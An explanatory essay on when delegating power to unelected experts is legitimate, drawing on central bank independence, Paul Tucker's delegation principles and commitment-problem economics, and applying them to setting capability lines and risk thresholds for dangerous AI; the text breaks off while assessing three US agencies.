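# When is it legitimate to delegate power to unelected experts? Central banks, independent agencies and the lines for dangerous AI capabilities

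## What does it mean to give power to officials nobody elected?

A legislature or government delegates when it gives another body the power to make decisions it could have made itself. Modern democracies delegate many decisions. Central banks set interest rates, competition authorities block mergers, and other regulators decide what banks, broadcasters and utilities may do. The people who run these bodies never stand for election, and often the politicians who appointed them cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome decision. Economists, lawyers and political theorists have long argued about when this is compatible with democracy. They have focused mainly on central banks, because central banks make large decisions and are well protected from politicians. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), where somebody has to decide which AI abilities are too dangerous to build or release.

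### The Bank of England after the Brexit vote

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, and the pound fell. A weaker pound makes imports more expensive, so the Bank of England expected prices to rise faster than the government's target of 2% a year. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), by the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster, opens with the choice this created for the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, the officials who set interest rates. The committee could have raised rates to hold inflation down, which would have reduced growth and employment, but it let inflation exceed the target for a time instead.

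The Bank stimulated the economy, so Van 't Klooster understates what it did by writing that it decided not to intervene. Its governor, Mark Carney (2016), wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the British finance minister, on 4 August that the committee had cut its interest rate from 0.5% to 0.25% and voted to buy £60 billion of government bonds and up to £10 billion of corporate bonds. It did this while forecasting inflation of 2.4% two and three years ahead. Even with the stimulus, unemployment would rise from 4.9% to around 5½%, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report Press Conference* that August.

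The best-known estimate came from a Bank of England speech Carney gave in December. He said that getting inflation back to 2% in three years' time would require interest rates about one percentage point higher over those years, which would put around 250,000 more people out of work. This was a forecast by the institution defending the decision. He also estimated that real wages, or what pay can buy, would probably end up about 4% below the Bank's pre-referendum expectations either way. The committee could not prevent that loss, but it could influence whether the loss came through higher prices for everybody or fewer jobs for some. Carney said openly that the committee was "choosing a period of somewhat higher consumer price inflation" in exchange for a smaller rise in unemployment.

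Voters could not remove the people who made the decision. In van 't Klooster's general description, members of independent central banks serve long, fixed terms, are often appointed on the bank's own recommendation, and lose their posts only for serious misconduct. A citizen furious about food prices could help vote out the government but not the committee.

Elected politicians had not vanished from the picture, however. Parliament had written the law under which the committee worked, and the Chancellor had set the target. Carney's August letter was itself a legal duty, which falls due whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. (The miss that triggered it was in the other direction: inflation in June stood at 0.5%.)

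### Degrees of insulation

Delegation comes in degrees, and a reason that justifies a mild form may not justify a strong one. In the mildest form, experts give advice, a minister decides, and the minister answers to voters for ignoring the advice. Paul Tucker, Deputy Governor of the Bank of England from 2009 to 2013, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that if the only problem were that politicians lack expertise, experts could advise them in public and leave the decision to them. So expertise, the most common defence of expert power, is not enough to justify letting experts decide.

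The next rung up is an agency under a minister or president. It makes decisions in its own name, but an elected politician has day-to-day leverage over it. Tucker's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, and he thinks the president's leverage gives its decisions some democratic cover.

Above that comes the independent agency, a public body that uses its powers towards a goal set in law, with protection from day-to-day direction by elected politicians. Tucker gives three marks by which to recognise one:

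- The agency controls its own policy instruments. A central bank moves its interest rate without waiting for a minister's signature.
- Its policymakers have job security, so a politician cannot change a decision by threatening to sack whoever makes it.
- Its budget lies outside annual politics, so the legislature cannot change a decision by threatening to cut off the money.

Several bodies that Americans often call independent fail the budget test. Tucker wrote in 2018 that the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, were not independent because Congress sets their budgets every year. He calls the SEC semi-independent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, passed, as did the British regulators of financial conduct and of communications. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also passed, although Tucker thinks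 it fails the conditions that would make its independence legitimate. These tests measure how independent a body is from politicians, not whether it should be. Tucker thinks the degree of independence usually reflects the balance of political forces when the legislature created the body, rather than any principle.

At the top is the constitutional court. A legislature can rewrite an agency's statute by an ordinary vote, but a court with the power to interpret the constitution can strike down the legislature's own laws, and undoing such a ruling takes a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the court. Some central banks have climbed part of the way up. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, cites a count of at least 78 national constitutions that refer to the central bank's status, and the mandate of the European Central Bank stands in a treaty that no single parliament can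 amend. (A mandate is the statement in law of a body's purpose, objective, powers and limits.)

The economist Paul Samuelson had this highest degree of independence in mind when he told the US Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a central bank like a Supreme Court, "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". Van 't Klooster takes him to mean that elected governments must always be able to reverse what unelected experts decide, and rejects that principle. He argues that there are too few elected officials to make every political decision, and that officials are right to delegate a decision when they know they lack the time or knowledge to make it. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial supervisors, and even leaving the conduct of war to the military. He finds it decisive that the principle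 would be undemocratic, because it would prevent an elected government from having an independent central bank even if the government judged that best and its voters agreed.

That reply is convincing for an agency that the next parliament can abolish. It is weaker when a majority writes an agency into a constitution or a treaty, because later majorities then lose the choice that van 't Klooster wants voters to keep.

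### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Central bankers answer Samuelson differently, saying that they do not choose ends at all. This answer relies on a distinction between goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective, and instrument independence, the freedom to choose only the means to an objective that others have set.

The Bank of England is the standard example of instrument independence. The government defines price stability as a 2% annual rise in consumer prices, and the Bank's committee sets the interest rate it thinks will achieve this. As Carney (2017) put it in *Lambda*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, "Society chooses the ends". The Federal Reserve has much more say over its goal. Congress told it to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking them, and the Federal Reserve itself decided that stable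 prices meant 2% inflation. According to van 't Klooster, the Bank of England is the only major central bank that receives its working definition of the target from the finance ministry.

Yet even the Bank of England made a choice in 2016 that the target did not settle. Carney's lecture takes its title from the symbol that economists use for what was left over. They often describe a central bank as trying to keep the following quantity, its "loss", as small as possible over time:

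Loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output − trend output)²

The first term grows as inflation moves away from the target, and the second as output moves away from what the economy can sustain, in either direction. Lambda (λ) is the weight on the second term. If λ is zero, the bank forces inflation back to target however many jobs are lost. The higher λ is, the more inflation the bank tolerates to protect output. When demand for goods rises or falls, λ hardly matters, because the interest rate that steadies inflation also steadies output. It matters after a shock like the fall of the pound, which pushes prices up while the economy weakens.

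The government gives the committee the target and some guidance on the trade-off, but no number for λ. Carney estimated λ from the Bank's record at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the whole period of inflation targeting, and about 0.25 for the years after the 2008 financial crisis. In his model, the later value means accepting roughly half a percentage point of inflation above target for each percentage point by which output falls short.

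Carney does not think this makes the committee a political body. Its instructions require it to put price stability first and explain its trade-offs, and its minutes show that members have mostly disagreed about how the economy works rather than about what they want from it. Their agreement about goals is weaker evidence than it seems, because members who all weigh jobs against prices in the same way have still chosen that weighting. Van 't Klooster seems right that this choice is political, though the target limits the committee's options.

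### Lawful, effective, legitimate

Disputes about bodies like this tend to run three questions together: whether the delegation is lawful, whether it works, and whether it is legitimate.

An agency's power is lawful if the legislature was entitled to delegate it and the agency has stayed within what it was given. What a legislature may delegate depends heavily on the country. American courts have let Congress delegate as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle", which can be as vague as the communications regulator's instruction to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". Under Germany's Basic Law, by Tucker's account, no agency other than the central bank can formally be independent. Two identical agencies could therefore differ in lawfulness because they are in different countries, which suggests that citizens deciding whether to accept an agency's authority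 need to know more than its legal status. Tucker adds that judges can stop an agency from using its power arbitrarily but cannot give it the democratic backing it lacks.

The historical evidence on whether delegation works is mixed. Carney reports that British retail price inflation averaged 9.5% from 1971 to 1992, and that unemployment fell and became steadier soon after the country adopted an inflation target. But ministers kept setting interest rates for several years after that, and the Act that made the Bank of England independent dates from 1998, so part of the credit belongs to the target rather than to the delegation. Both elected governments and central banks have also failed. Van 't Klooster's examples are the Thatcher government, which destroyed 15% of the country's industry with a monetary policy that the Bank of England opposed, and Weimar Germany's central bank, which helped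 to bring about hyperinflation.

A body has legitimacy when people have reason to accept its right to make a decision, even if they dislike the decision. Legitimacy does not depend on the decision being good. A voter whose party has lost an election can think the winner's policies are foolish and still have reason to accept its right to govern. Legitimacy also differs from popularity, since people sometimes accept a body without good reason or resent one they have good reason to accept. Van 't Klooster considers an independent central bank legitimate if the elected government can justify having created it, based on plausible facts and reasonable moral beliefs. Tucker asks whether the body's design and operation fit the society's deepest political values, and derives a list of conditions from that test.

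Few people question an agency's right to make decisions while it is doing well. Tucker argues that legitimacy matters because every agency will eventually do badly. When an elected government fails, voters can remove it, so they can despise the government without giving up on the system. They can't vote out a central bank's committee, and Tucker expects their anger to gradually reduce trust in government itself unless they understand why the committee has its power and can see a principle behind it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he calls it foolhardy to rest legitimacy on an unbroken run of good results.

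The 2008 financial crisis was such a failure. Carney later conceded that price stability, narrowly defined, had become "a dangerous distraction" while debts built up across the economy. Britain responded by giving the Bank a second independent committee, responsible for financial stability. Politicians plainly still accepted the Bank's authority, but this does not show whether the public had good reason to accept it too.

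### Capability lines and risk thresholds

In AI, these decisions concern two kinds of limit. A capability line, which many sources call a "capability threshold", is a stated level of AI ability at which set restrictions or safeguards are required. For example, a developer might commit to putting certain protections in place before releasing any system that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm that somebody has judged to be too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a cybercrime example in which the chance that criminals will use a system to do economic damage worth X must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

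The summary recommends that companies settle the risk threshold first, use it to help set capability lines, and then base decisions mainly on those lines, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to use directly. It leaves X and Y blank and describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to define such thresholds. Whoever fills in those blanks decides how much danger the public must live with in return for the technology's benefits, much as the Monetary Policy Committee decided how much inflation to accept in return for jobs. Few elected politicians have the expertise to do this, and if they hand the work to experts, the people who bear the danger will need a reason to accept the judgement of officials they cannot vote out.

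## Why would elected politicians give such power away?

Politicians usually compete for power, so it is odd that they sometimes give it up voluntarily. When Britain's Labour Party won office in 1997, one of its first acts was to hand control of interest rates to the Bank of England. Economists usually explain such decisions by arguing that a government gains from making promises it cannot easily break. A less flattering explanation is that politicians want somebody else to take the blame.

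### Promises that nobody believes

Economists explain such delegation by time inconsistency. A promise that is best to make today becomes tempting to break later, so nobody believes it. Kydland and Prescott gave the idea its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the Nobel Prize in 2004. Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

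Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but if a government were known for cancelling patents, there would soon be few new inventions.

Nobody in these examples is foolish or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymakers weigh the whole future correctly at every step, and everyone agrees on the goal. The result is still bad because people act on what they expect a later government to choose, and when that government makes its choice, it has no reason to consider how those expectations affected what people did.

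Inflation works in a similar way. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. The surprise also reduces the real value of the government's debts. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reckoned that one extra percentage point of unexpected inflation would take about $10 billion off the real value of American public debt, then around $1 trillion. But if everybody expects the inflation, they build it into wages and interest rates, and these gains disappear.

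Barro and Gordon put the government's problem in one line, where π is inflation:

Loss = ½π² − b × (π − expected π)

The government wants the loss to be as small as possible. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. Barro and Gordon give this term an adjustable weight, which is 1 here. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation, and b is the benefit per percentage point.

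Suppose b is 4 and people have already formed their expectations. Raising inflation from 0% to 1% does 0.5 of harm and brings a benefit of 4, so the government does it. Going from 3% to 4% is still worthwhile, since it does 3.5 of harm for the same benefit. Going from 4% to 5% would do 4.5 of harm, so the government stops at 4%, whatever people had expected.

People can do this sum too, so they expect 4%. The surprise is then zero, output gains nothing, and the country ends up with 4% inflation and a loss of 8. The possible outcomes are:

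| People expect | The government delivers | Surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | none | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +4 points | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | none | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | −4 points | 16 |

If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the loss would fall from 8 to 0. But a promise alone isn't enough, because once people believe it, the government can lower the loss further, to −8, by breaking it. The government also can't simply keep inflation at zero and wait for people to notice. If people expect 4% inflation and get 0%, wages are too high for the prices firms can charge, so firms cut jobs and the loss rises to 16.

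Reputation helps a little. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the worst for one period and then forgive. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 next period, and since governments care less about later losses, it cheats. It can keep a less ambitious promise. By their formulas, a government that counts next period's losses at 90% of today's can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2%, while one that counts them at half can go no lower than about 1.3%. A government focused on the next election therefore has the most to gain from binding itself to low inflation.

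### Appointing somebody stricter than the public

Kydland and Prescott proposed binding policymakers with rules. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested instead choosing an official who cares more about inflation than the public does. Economists call such an official a conservative central banker.

Suppose the official counts the harm from inflation four times as heavily. By the same calculation, the official now stops at 1%, because he or she sees more harm than benefit in going further. People know who is in charge and expect 1%. Measured by the public's preferences, the loss falls from 8 to 0.5. Putting this official in charge is a credible commitment, an arrangement that makes a promise believable by making it hard or damaging to break. It works even though the official has no promise to keep and simply does what he or she prefers.

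The disadvantage is that a strict official does less to help the economy after a shock. Suppose an oil shock throws people out of work after they have formed their inflation expectations, so that each point of surprise inflation is now worth 8 instead of 4. The government would have let inflation rise from 4% to 8%, stimulating the economy with four points of surprise inflation. The strict official, who has a low λ in the terms of Mark Carney's lecture, lets it rise from 1% to 2%, which provides a quarter as much stimulus. Rogoff shows that when these shocks are large, such an official makes employment swing more than society would like. His ideal official therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

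Decades later, Rogoff (2021) returned to this trade-off between credibility and flexibility in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*. The economist Milton Friedman had wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Rogoff points out that Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that made the demand for money unstable, and that a constitutional rule would have locked in the mistake. Later economists proposed escape clauses that suspend the normal arrangement after a big enough shock.

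When Rogoff tried to publish his model, referees objected that a government could take away a central bank's independence whenever convenient. If a government can't bind itself to keep inflation low, why can it bind itself to leave the central bank alone? Rogoff's answer is that independence creates enough friction to deter interference. This seems right but incomplete. A minister can cut interest rates in an afternoon, whereas repealing a statute takes a bill, a debate and a vote, all in public. But the protection depends on how much a government would suffer for changing the law, which differs between countries and which the model leaves out.

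### Does independence actually lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation tended to be higher and more variable. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment, and the chart of inflation against independence went into textbooks. One example, Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, plots average inflation from 1955 to 1988.

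Governments around the world made their central banks more independent in the 1980s and 1990s, and inflation, which was still above 40% in 45 countries in 1992, fell almost everywhere. Rogoff accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers played a part, but he thinks the dates at which different countries got inflation down leave "little question" that independence mattered most.

But a correlation like this could easily have another cause. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that both low inflation and independent central banks come from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and has the political strength to act on that dislike. His index of that strength scores a country higher if, for example, its banks offer every kind of financial service and so share an outlook, or if it has a federal constitution. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across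 Countries?*, report that once Posen accounts for this index, independence no longer predicts inflation.

Posen also raises a problem for the theory. If people believe an independent central bank's promise, they should moderate their wage demands as soon as the bank announces lower inflation, and fewer people should lose their jobs as inflation comes down. Posen cites several studies that found reducing inflation led to no fewer job losses where central banks were more independent, and if anything to more. So even if independence reduces inflation, it may do so because the bank is willing to tolerate unemployment, with credibility contributing little. That matters for legitimacy because some people would then be losing their jobs to bring inflation down.

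Campillo and Miron tested central bank independence against a longer list of rival explanations, using average inflation from 1973 to 1994. Among eighteen high-income countries, before accounting for other factors, a country whose central bank was one standard deviation more independent than average had inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower. When they accounted for eight other factors, including openness to trade, government debt and past inflation, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Outside the high-income countries, greater independence went with higher inflation, though not reliably.

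This is weaker evidence against independence than it looks. With only eighteen countries, it is hard to separate the effects of nine factors, so a real effect could easily go undetected. The added factors also included each country's inflation between 1948 and 1972. If an independent central bank had already kept prices steady in those years, controlling for that earlier inflation would hide some of the bank's effect.

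Central bank independence is also hard to measure. The indices mostly score legal rules on appointments, objectives and government instructions, which don't always reflect practice. Posen notes that some developing countries pursue inflationary policies regardless of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* questions how researchers turn these rules into numbers. It adds that some of the data mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although central banks perform quite differently under the two.

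Later studies have not settled the matter. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, looked at reforms over time and found that independence had the largest effect in countries with middling checks on their politicians. Countries with strong checks already have tolerable policy, and politicians who face very weak checks ignore the new law. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the general quality of a country's institutions predicted good performance and central bank independence had no significant effect. But independence had become normal in rich countries by the period that study covers, so comparing them can reveal little about its effect.

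Rich countries with more independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. It is much less clear whether passing an independence law *causes* low inflation, and any effect probably depends on who will defend the law afterwards.

The argument also assumes that governments are tempted to allow too much inflation. Lawrence Summers, who had co-written the 1993 study, told Paul Tucker in 2017 that this reasoning loses its force when inflation is too low, and that central bank independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form. Tucker replied that politicians have trouble keeping commitments whether inflation is too high or too low. He argued that after 2008 they would have hesitated to cut interest rates as far as the economy needed, for fear of losing savers' votes, and that investors would not have trusted them not to inflate away the public debt. Inflation surged again in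 2022, so the low inflation that Summers's objection depended on did not last.

### Which tasks politicians should hand over, and which they do

Almost every area of policy, including taxes, pensions and defence, involves promises that somebody will later want to break. If that were enough to justify delegation, little would be left to vote on. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005) and two related papers titled *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini tried to work out which tasks should go to politicians and which to bureaucrats.

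In their model, politicians want to win the next election, so they need to please enough voters by polling day. Officials want a reputation for competence, so they try to do well at whatever task the law sets them. Officials therefore suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, as well as tasks where politicians would think too short-term or powerful interests have a lot at stake. Politicians do better when the public's wishes are unclear or may change, or when a policy creates losers whom the government should compensate through another policy. Tucker adds that officials' incentives work only if the law sets them a clear task and society admires people for doing it well.

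By these tests, drawing capability lines for AI is a mixed case. The task is technical, and powerful companies have a lot at stake in it. Both are reasons to give it to officials. But nobody knows how much danger the public would accept in exchange for the benefits, which is a reason to leave it to politicians.

Self-interested politicians won't necessarily delegate the tasks that society would want them to. In Alesina and Tabellini's account, they keep the tasks that let them reward supporters and attract campaign money, and prefer to hand over risky ones so that officials take the blame when things go badly. Delegating interest rates fits both this explanation and the nobler one, since someone has to make borrowing more expensive and voters resent it. Tucker describes a more partisan motive. A left-wing party whose opponents say it can't be trusted with inflation can remove the issue by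 giving control of interest rates to a central bank, which may help explain why Labour acted so quickly in 1997.

An independent body can be legitimate even if ministers created it partly to be rid of the job, as long as the government can publicly defend it on grounds that citizens have reason to accept. But the motive affects what kind of body they create. A government that wants its promise believed has reason to give officials a precise objective, because people can then see whether the officials are meeting it. One that wants to avoid blame can leave the objective vague and criticise the officials whatever they decide. Delegating decisions about AI capability lines would appeal to a government that wants to avoid blame, because a line that is too loose may lead to a disaster and one that is too strict may lose the country an industry.

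Expertise plays a smaller part in the decision to delegate than one might expect, since experts could supply it as public advisers. But advisers can't stop a minister from breaking a promise later, which is Tucker's reason for letting officials decide.

*Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, 2005) describes a politician who privately knows that public opinion is wrong. If he follows it and things go badly, he probably keeps his seat because everybody made the same mistake, but if he goes against it and turns out to be wrong, he looks incompetent and loses. He therefore has reason to ignore what he knows, even when no promise is at stake. An official with a long term of office can act on the better information and has more reason to spend years learning the job. The drawback is that nobody can remove an official who turns out to be incompetent.

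Tucker could reply that publishing the experts' advice would change public opinion, so the politician could safely follow it. That works if voters trust the experts. When they don't, Eggertsson and Le Borgne have a case for delegation that relies only on expertise and election pressure. It covers only a narrow class of decisions, because they assume people want the same things and disagree only about how to get them.

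### Do capability lines face the same temptation?

The flood plain is a closer parallel to AI than inflation is. Suppose a government announces that nobody may release a system above a certain capability line until strong safeguards are in place. A developer then spends billions of dollars building one without the safeguards. By now the money is gone, hospitals and businesses want to use the product, and the harm is only a probability. The government will be tempted to move the line. If developers expect this, they have less reason to pay for safeguards, just as builders on the flood plain have no reason to move uphill.

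So there is a commitment problem, at least if developers look ahead in this way. An independent body could help, particularly if its members worried more about catastrophe than the average voter does. But such members would also be slow to relax the line when they should, for instance if a system above it could speed up work on a vaccine during a pandemic. Friedman's money rule is a warning here as well, because AI changes much faster than payment systems did, and a line that made sense when the legislature wrote it may soon be in the wrong place. Moving the line because the evidence has changed does not break a promise, but it can look to outsiders as if it does.

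A developer has already given up a commitment of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

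The reference to competitors suggests that the problem is a race. It could also be time inconsistency, because the pledge was easy to make while dangerous systems were far off and harder to keep as they came closer, and the company that made it could also rewrite it. One test is whether the company would still want to abandon its pledge if every rival were bound by the same one. If so, the problem is temptation, and somebody needs to hold the company to its word. But if the company would pause as long as the others did, holding it alone to its word would only make it lose the race. The new condition doesn't settle the question, since a company that wants to carry on for the revenue can always cite its competitors.

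Delegation solves only one of these problems. In Barro and Gordon's example, a believed promise cuts a country's loss from 8 to 0 whatever other countries do. In a race, each country's result also depends on what the other does. Suppose two countries each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by pushing ahead whatever the other does, so both push ahead and score 1, although both would prefer 3. If one of them then sets up an incorruptible body to enforce its capability line, its promise is perfectly credible, but its score falls from 1 to 0 because the other country still does better by pushing ahead.

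A national law can stop a race between companies in the same country by holding them all to the same line, and a minister could enforce it. Making the enforcer independent helps only if the minister would later be tempted to relax the line. Neither the law nor the independence binds developers abroad. For that, governments need an agreement with each other and a way to check that each is keeping it. An independent body could then be useful again, because a foreign government has more reason to trust a line that won't change after the next election.

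Without such an agreement, foreign competition would threaten the body's independence, because a government that sees a rival pulling ahead will want to overrule the body's officials or change their statute. Rogoff's referees would ask what stops it. For central banks, Posen's answer is the financial sector, which notices when politicians interfere and objects loudly. Posen concludes that without such a defender, granting independence may not reduce inflation in the long run. An AI capability line restrains the companies with the most at stake in it, while the people it protects are scattered and mostly unorganised. If Posen is right about central banks, a body that draws such lines would need organised defenders too, and it is not obvious who they would be.

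## Which conditions are said to make such power legitimate?

Since commitment problems arise in nearly all areas of government, a legislature needs other grounds for deciding which powers to delegate. Paul Tucker proposes a set of conditions that he calls the Principles for Delegation. It includes seven criteria for whether to delegate, five precepts for how to design the body, some limits on giving one body several jobs, and an appeal for self-restraint. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz reprint the full list in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a May 2018 commentary in Money and Banking.

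### Whether to delegate

Tucker wants a wide public debate before any power goes to an independent agency. He would then allow it only if seven things are true:

1. The legislature can say what the goal is. Without a stated goal, officials will choose their own.
2. The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable, and the problem imposes a major cost on society. This stops one party from putting its own policy beyond its opponents' reach. In a 2018 talk at Chatham House, Tucker gave American environmental policy as a field that fails, because many people were furious that the Trump administration was diluting the previous rules and many others were delighted. Hardly anybody wants high and volatile inflation.
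3. Politicians would struggle to stick to the policy. If they wouldn't, voters would lose control of a decision and get nothing in return.
4. The body's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it know the field. Officials shouldn't have to answer for results they can't produce, and the public shouldn't have to take their word for how well they are doing. When people proposed that the Bank of England should target productivity growth, Tucker replied that Parliament could certainly measure it, but asked whether the Bank had any reliable way of raising it.
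5. Officials won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, and their decisions won't shift political power from one group to another. Otherwise they would be settling the questions that people elect a parliament to settle.
6. The legislature's committees have the capacity to oversee the body, and to judge separately whether the whole arrangement is working. Otherwise nobody looks until something goes wrong. The chair of one British parliamentary committee complained of having more bodies to oversee than it could manage. Tucker's response was that there should be fewer independent bodies, even if ministers did the work less well for a while.
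7. Society can reward good officials with esteem. They can't lose an election, so without a reputation to protect they might chase popularity or pursue their own causes.

In his review of Tucker's book, Jens van 't Klooster reads the fifth criterion as allowing even decisions that make some people richer and others poorer, provided the mandate specifies what officials should do when they face such a choice.

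### How to design the body

Tucker's first precept is that the legislature should set out the body's purpose, objectives, powers and limits in terms that the public can broadly understand and outsiders can check. It should rank multiple objectives strictly, so that officials turn to the second only after meeting the first. Officials with a vague or unranked mandate can present almost anything they do as a success. One of Tucker's bad examples, which the political scientist Philip Wallach highlights in The American Interest, is the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress created it in 2008 to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system, but these goals conflict, and choosing between them decides who benefits.

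The same precept protects citizens from the officials and the officials from politicians. The body shouldn't write criminal laws, bring criminal prosecutions, impose ruinous fines or restrict individual freedom more than its goal requires. To be independent, its policymakers need secure jobs, a protected budget and control of their tools. If politicians can override its decisions, the statute must say so and they must do it openly, which stops ministers from pressuring officials in private.

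The second precept, on procedures, is mainly meant to stop power from concentrating in one person. Tucker wants a committee whose members have equal votes and long terms that end at different times, and he wants at least two people or bodies to approve each appointment. He also wants some separation between the people who write rules and those who judge individual cases. Several British regulators instead have a chief executive and a part-time board. Tucker asked board members he knew whether a parliamentary committee had questioned them before they took office, whether the regulator published their votes, and whether they ever testified about its policy. They said no each time. When he asked cabinet ministers who made policy at one such regulator, they always named a single person.

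Under the third precept, the body publishes the principles that will guide its discretion, so that it treats similar cases the same way. Tucker contrasts this with how central banks approached emergency loans to troubled banks before 2008.

The fourth condition is enough openness for legislators to judge both the officials and the system, since hearings are only for show without it. A Labour member of Parliament once told Tucker and the Bank of England's governor that they gave elegant answers and went back to their building, and that he couldn't tell whether the hearing had made any difference. They replied that as long as the law made them independent, they had a duty to decide for themselves, and that the hearings were there to help Parliament decide whether to keep the law. It also helps if officials are open about their disagreements. Tucker complained in 2018 that the Bank's financial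 stability committee had voted unanimously for seven years, which gave members of Parliament little idea what to challenge.

Under the fifth precept, the law should set out in advance what happens when a body reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis, and only elected politicians should extend those powers. Officials should also try to consult elected politicians before using an existing legal power in a way nobody imagined when the law passed. This prevents officials from quietly acquiring new powers because only they could act quickly. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted politicians in this way.

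Another danger is that the leaders of a body with several jobs will tend to neglect whichever one the public notices least. Interest rates affect people's mortgages every month, while bank regulation is mostly invisible until a bank fails. Tucker would therefore combine jobs only if they are closely connected, each meets the criteria on its own, and combining them produces materially better results. Each job should have its own objective and its own committee, and most members of each committee should not sit on any of the others. He also worries about one body accumulating too much power. While he was at the Bank of England, influential Conservatives wanted to give it more functions, and he turned them down because he thought the Bank would become too powerful for the country's good.

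The last condition is self-restraint, which no statute can supply. Officials with a public platform and a secure job should stay out of debates unrelated to their work, or people will start to see them as partisans. Tucker cites Janet Yellen, who gave a speech about inequality soon after becoming chair of the Federal Reserve and barely connected it to the Fed's policies. The speech confirmed a suspicion in Washington that the Fed leaned Democratic. In India, Raghuram Rajan gave speeches about tolerance while he was governor of the central bank, and Tucker believes they are why he didn't get a second term.

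### Incentives and values

Economists tend to judge an institution by whether its incentives lead self-interested officials to do their job. Tucker thinks its design must also fit the values that people in a democracy already hold about self-government, the rule of law and the separation of powers. A single official with a huge bonus for hitting the inflation target might have excellent incentives, but the arrangement would conflict with a long-standing distrust of concentrated power.

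An arrangement that offends these values can also persist because it suits everyone involved. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues this has happened in the United States. Members of Congress have strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, and the Supreme Court has reason to let them, because government would otherwise stop working. So in many fields an unelected regulator or judge makes the law.

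Tucker uses what he calls a robustness test to find out whether a design fits a society's values. He asks whether conservatives, liberals, republicans (in the old sense of people who want citizens to be free of arbitrary power) and moderate social democrats would each have reasons to accept it without coercion or deception. He adds a condition whenever one tradition raises a serious worry, rather than keeping only what all four already agree on, which is why the list is so long. For instance, the limit on restricting freedom comes from liberal concern for rights, and the voting committee comes from a dislike of concentrated power.

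Tucker's slides for a 2018 lecture sort public tasks by the result:

| | Meets the conditions | Could meet them after reform | Cannot meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An independent agency has the task** | Legitimate, and the public is better off | A legitimacy problem that reform can fix | A legitimacy problem that reform cannot fix |
| **Politicians have the task** | Does not arise | The public is missing a benefit | Sensible |

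The bottom right-hand cell covers tasks that politicians should keep, because no amount of careful drafting will make an independent agency legitimate for them.

### Three American agencies

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz applied the criteria to the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as they stood in 2018. These verdicts are theirs, not Tucker's.

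The Federal Reserve does best, but it falls short in several respects. In monetary policy, it has partly made up for its unranked goals by concentrating on low and stable inflation, so outsiders can follow its choices and results. Its work on keeping the financial system resilient is much harder to check. Congress never said how much resilience it wanted, for example by stating how often it would accept a crisis like that of 2008. Much of the evidence is confidential information about particular firms, and officials have to work with foreign regulators in private. No one can reliably predict how much effect the newer tools will have. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz still find the case for independence compelling for both jobs. They suggest reforms, such as a ban on lending to organisations that the Federal Reserve knows to be insolvent.

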